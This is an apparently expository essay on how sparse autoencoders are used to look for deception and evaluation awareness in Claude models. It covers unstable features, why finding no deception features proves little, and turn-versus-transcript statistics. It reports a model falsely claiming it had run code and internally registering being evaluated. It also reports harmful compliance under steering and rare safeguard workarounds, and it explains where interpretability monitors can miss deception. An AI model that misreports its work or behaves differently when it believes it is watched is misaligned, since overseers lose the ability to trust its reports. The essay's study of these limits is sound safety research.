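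An autoencoder can find features that are active on particular words even in a random transformer, because the model's internal state still starts as a vector that stands for the current token. These features are easy to describe and predict. Suppose 60% of a trained model's features respond to single words and score 0.90, while 40% represent abstract concepts and score 0.75. The average is 0.84. A random model whose features all respond to single words and score 0.84 would have the same average without having learned anything. A high score for one feature still means that its description predicts when it is active, but the average does not show that training produced the features.

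Each label also belongs to one particular dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each had 16,384 features. A feature counted as recurring in another autoencoder if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. A feature's chance of recurring averaged about 75%, but relatively few features were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

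Removing the unstable features affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose explanations more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. The labels of Anthropic's four features resemble those of stable features, but GPT-2 is a much smaller model, and testing whether the four features are stable would still require training the autoencoder again.

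Even when individual features did not recur across seeds, the features together spanned similar directions. One dictionary may therefore use two features to represent what another represents with three. An increase in one of these features would then be specific to that dictionary, and researchers would have to combine the related features' contributions to find out whether the model had changed.

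### No deception features in the lists

Anthropic also reports that its comparison of the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no features related to deception or secrecy. It treats this as evidence against the model trying to fool its evaluators, but adds that the experiments cannot rule this out. This caution is needed because a claim that no such features appeared depends much more on how the scores are summarized than a claim that one feature matters.

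A list of the largest changes omits any feature that was equally active in both versions, however active it was. Averaging also dilutes brief activations, as it does for harmful requests in long prompts. If a deception feature had an activation of 10 on five tokens in one of 100 transcripts, each 5,000 tokens long, those five tokens would add only 0.0001 to its overall average. A feature could also miss the top ten because of the unit its activation is measured in.

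The dictionary might not have a deception feature. Autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, so they may leave out rare ones, and adding features may not help. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies concepts that vary continuously, like position on a circle. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller arc. In one simulation, a single such concept took up most of the dictionary, and an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they trained autoencoders on artificial concepts that also varied in strength, the improvement from adding features levelled off early.

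Even if a dictionary contains a deception feature, that feature might be inactive during deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can split a concept among several features, or a specialised feature can take over part of a broader feature's role. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

A better way to look for deception is to find features for it in advance and track them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that selected features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking and sampled transcripts throughout post-training. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If such a search finds nothing, researchers can put an upper limit on how common deception is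 only if they know how often the search detects deception that is present. For example, if it detected 80% of planted cases and then found nothing in 1,000 independent transcripts, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.4% of similar transcripts were deceptive.

The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide some separate evidence. When Anthropic inhibited the model's evaluation awareness, the most common failure was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, not pursuing hidden goals. A model that behaved well only to fool its evaluators might have revealed such goals once it believed the scenario was real. However, these tests cover few situations, and steering did not completely remove evaluation awareness.

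### Typical transcripts and rare behaviour

Averages over transcripts raise a different problem when the conclusion concerns rare behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives internal readings by transcript and by turn. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

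| Awareness detected in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Internal awareness appears in 6.8% of turns but about 29% of transcripts. The transcript figure is higher because a transcript counts if awareness occurs in any of its turns. If turns were independent, a rate of 6.8% per turn would produce awareness in about 30% of five-turn transcripts. Including unclear cases would raise the share of turns to 16.2%.

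Anthropic considered an awareness rate of 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to say that it understood the model's behaviour in edge cases reasonably comprehensively. The rate helps in estimating how many tests awareness might have compromised, but not whether the remaining tests included the rare situations in which the model would do harm. If 710 out of 1,000 transcripts showed no awareness and no harmful behaviour, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million conversations, even if those 710 were a random sample of real use. A claim about edge cases therefore depends mostly on the other evidence, such as tests that deliberately search for failures.

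Selecting unusual cases creates the opposite problem. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the internal state at one token into a written description. A Claude model with access to these descriptions searched for differences between the internal state and the written output. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

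In one transcript, the model had no way to run code but claimed that one version of a game strategy had won in its test runs. The descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript shows that the claim was false, so only the conclusion that the model knew this depends on the descriptions. In another transcript, the model handled a long emotional-support conversation well, but descriptions at several positions referred to scoring and evaluation, which neither the user nor the model had mentioned.

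The second kind of finding needs an error rate. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, a search through 5,000 tokens of an ordinary conversation would turn up about five such mentions. Running the same search on unremarkable transcripts would show how many to expect. The published analysis does not include this comparison, the share of transcripts that show each pattern, or any intervention on the internal states.

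If the descriptions are accurate, these examples can show that a pattern occurs, but not how often it occurs in the released model. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates significant misalignment. The card's evidence on frequency comes from monitoring the model's behaviour during internal use, which found it working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions.
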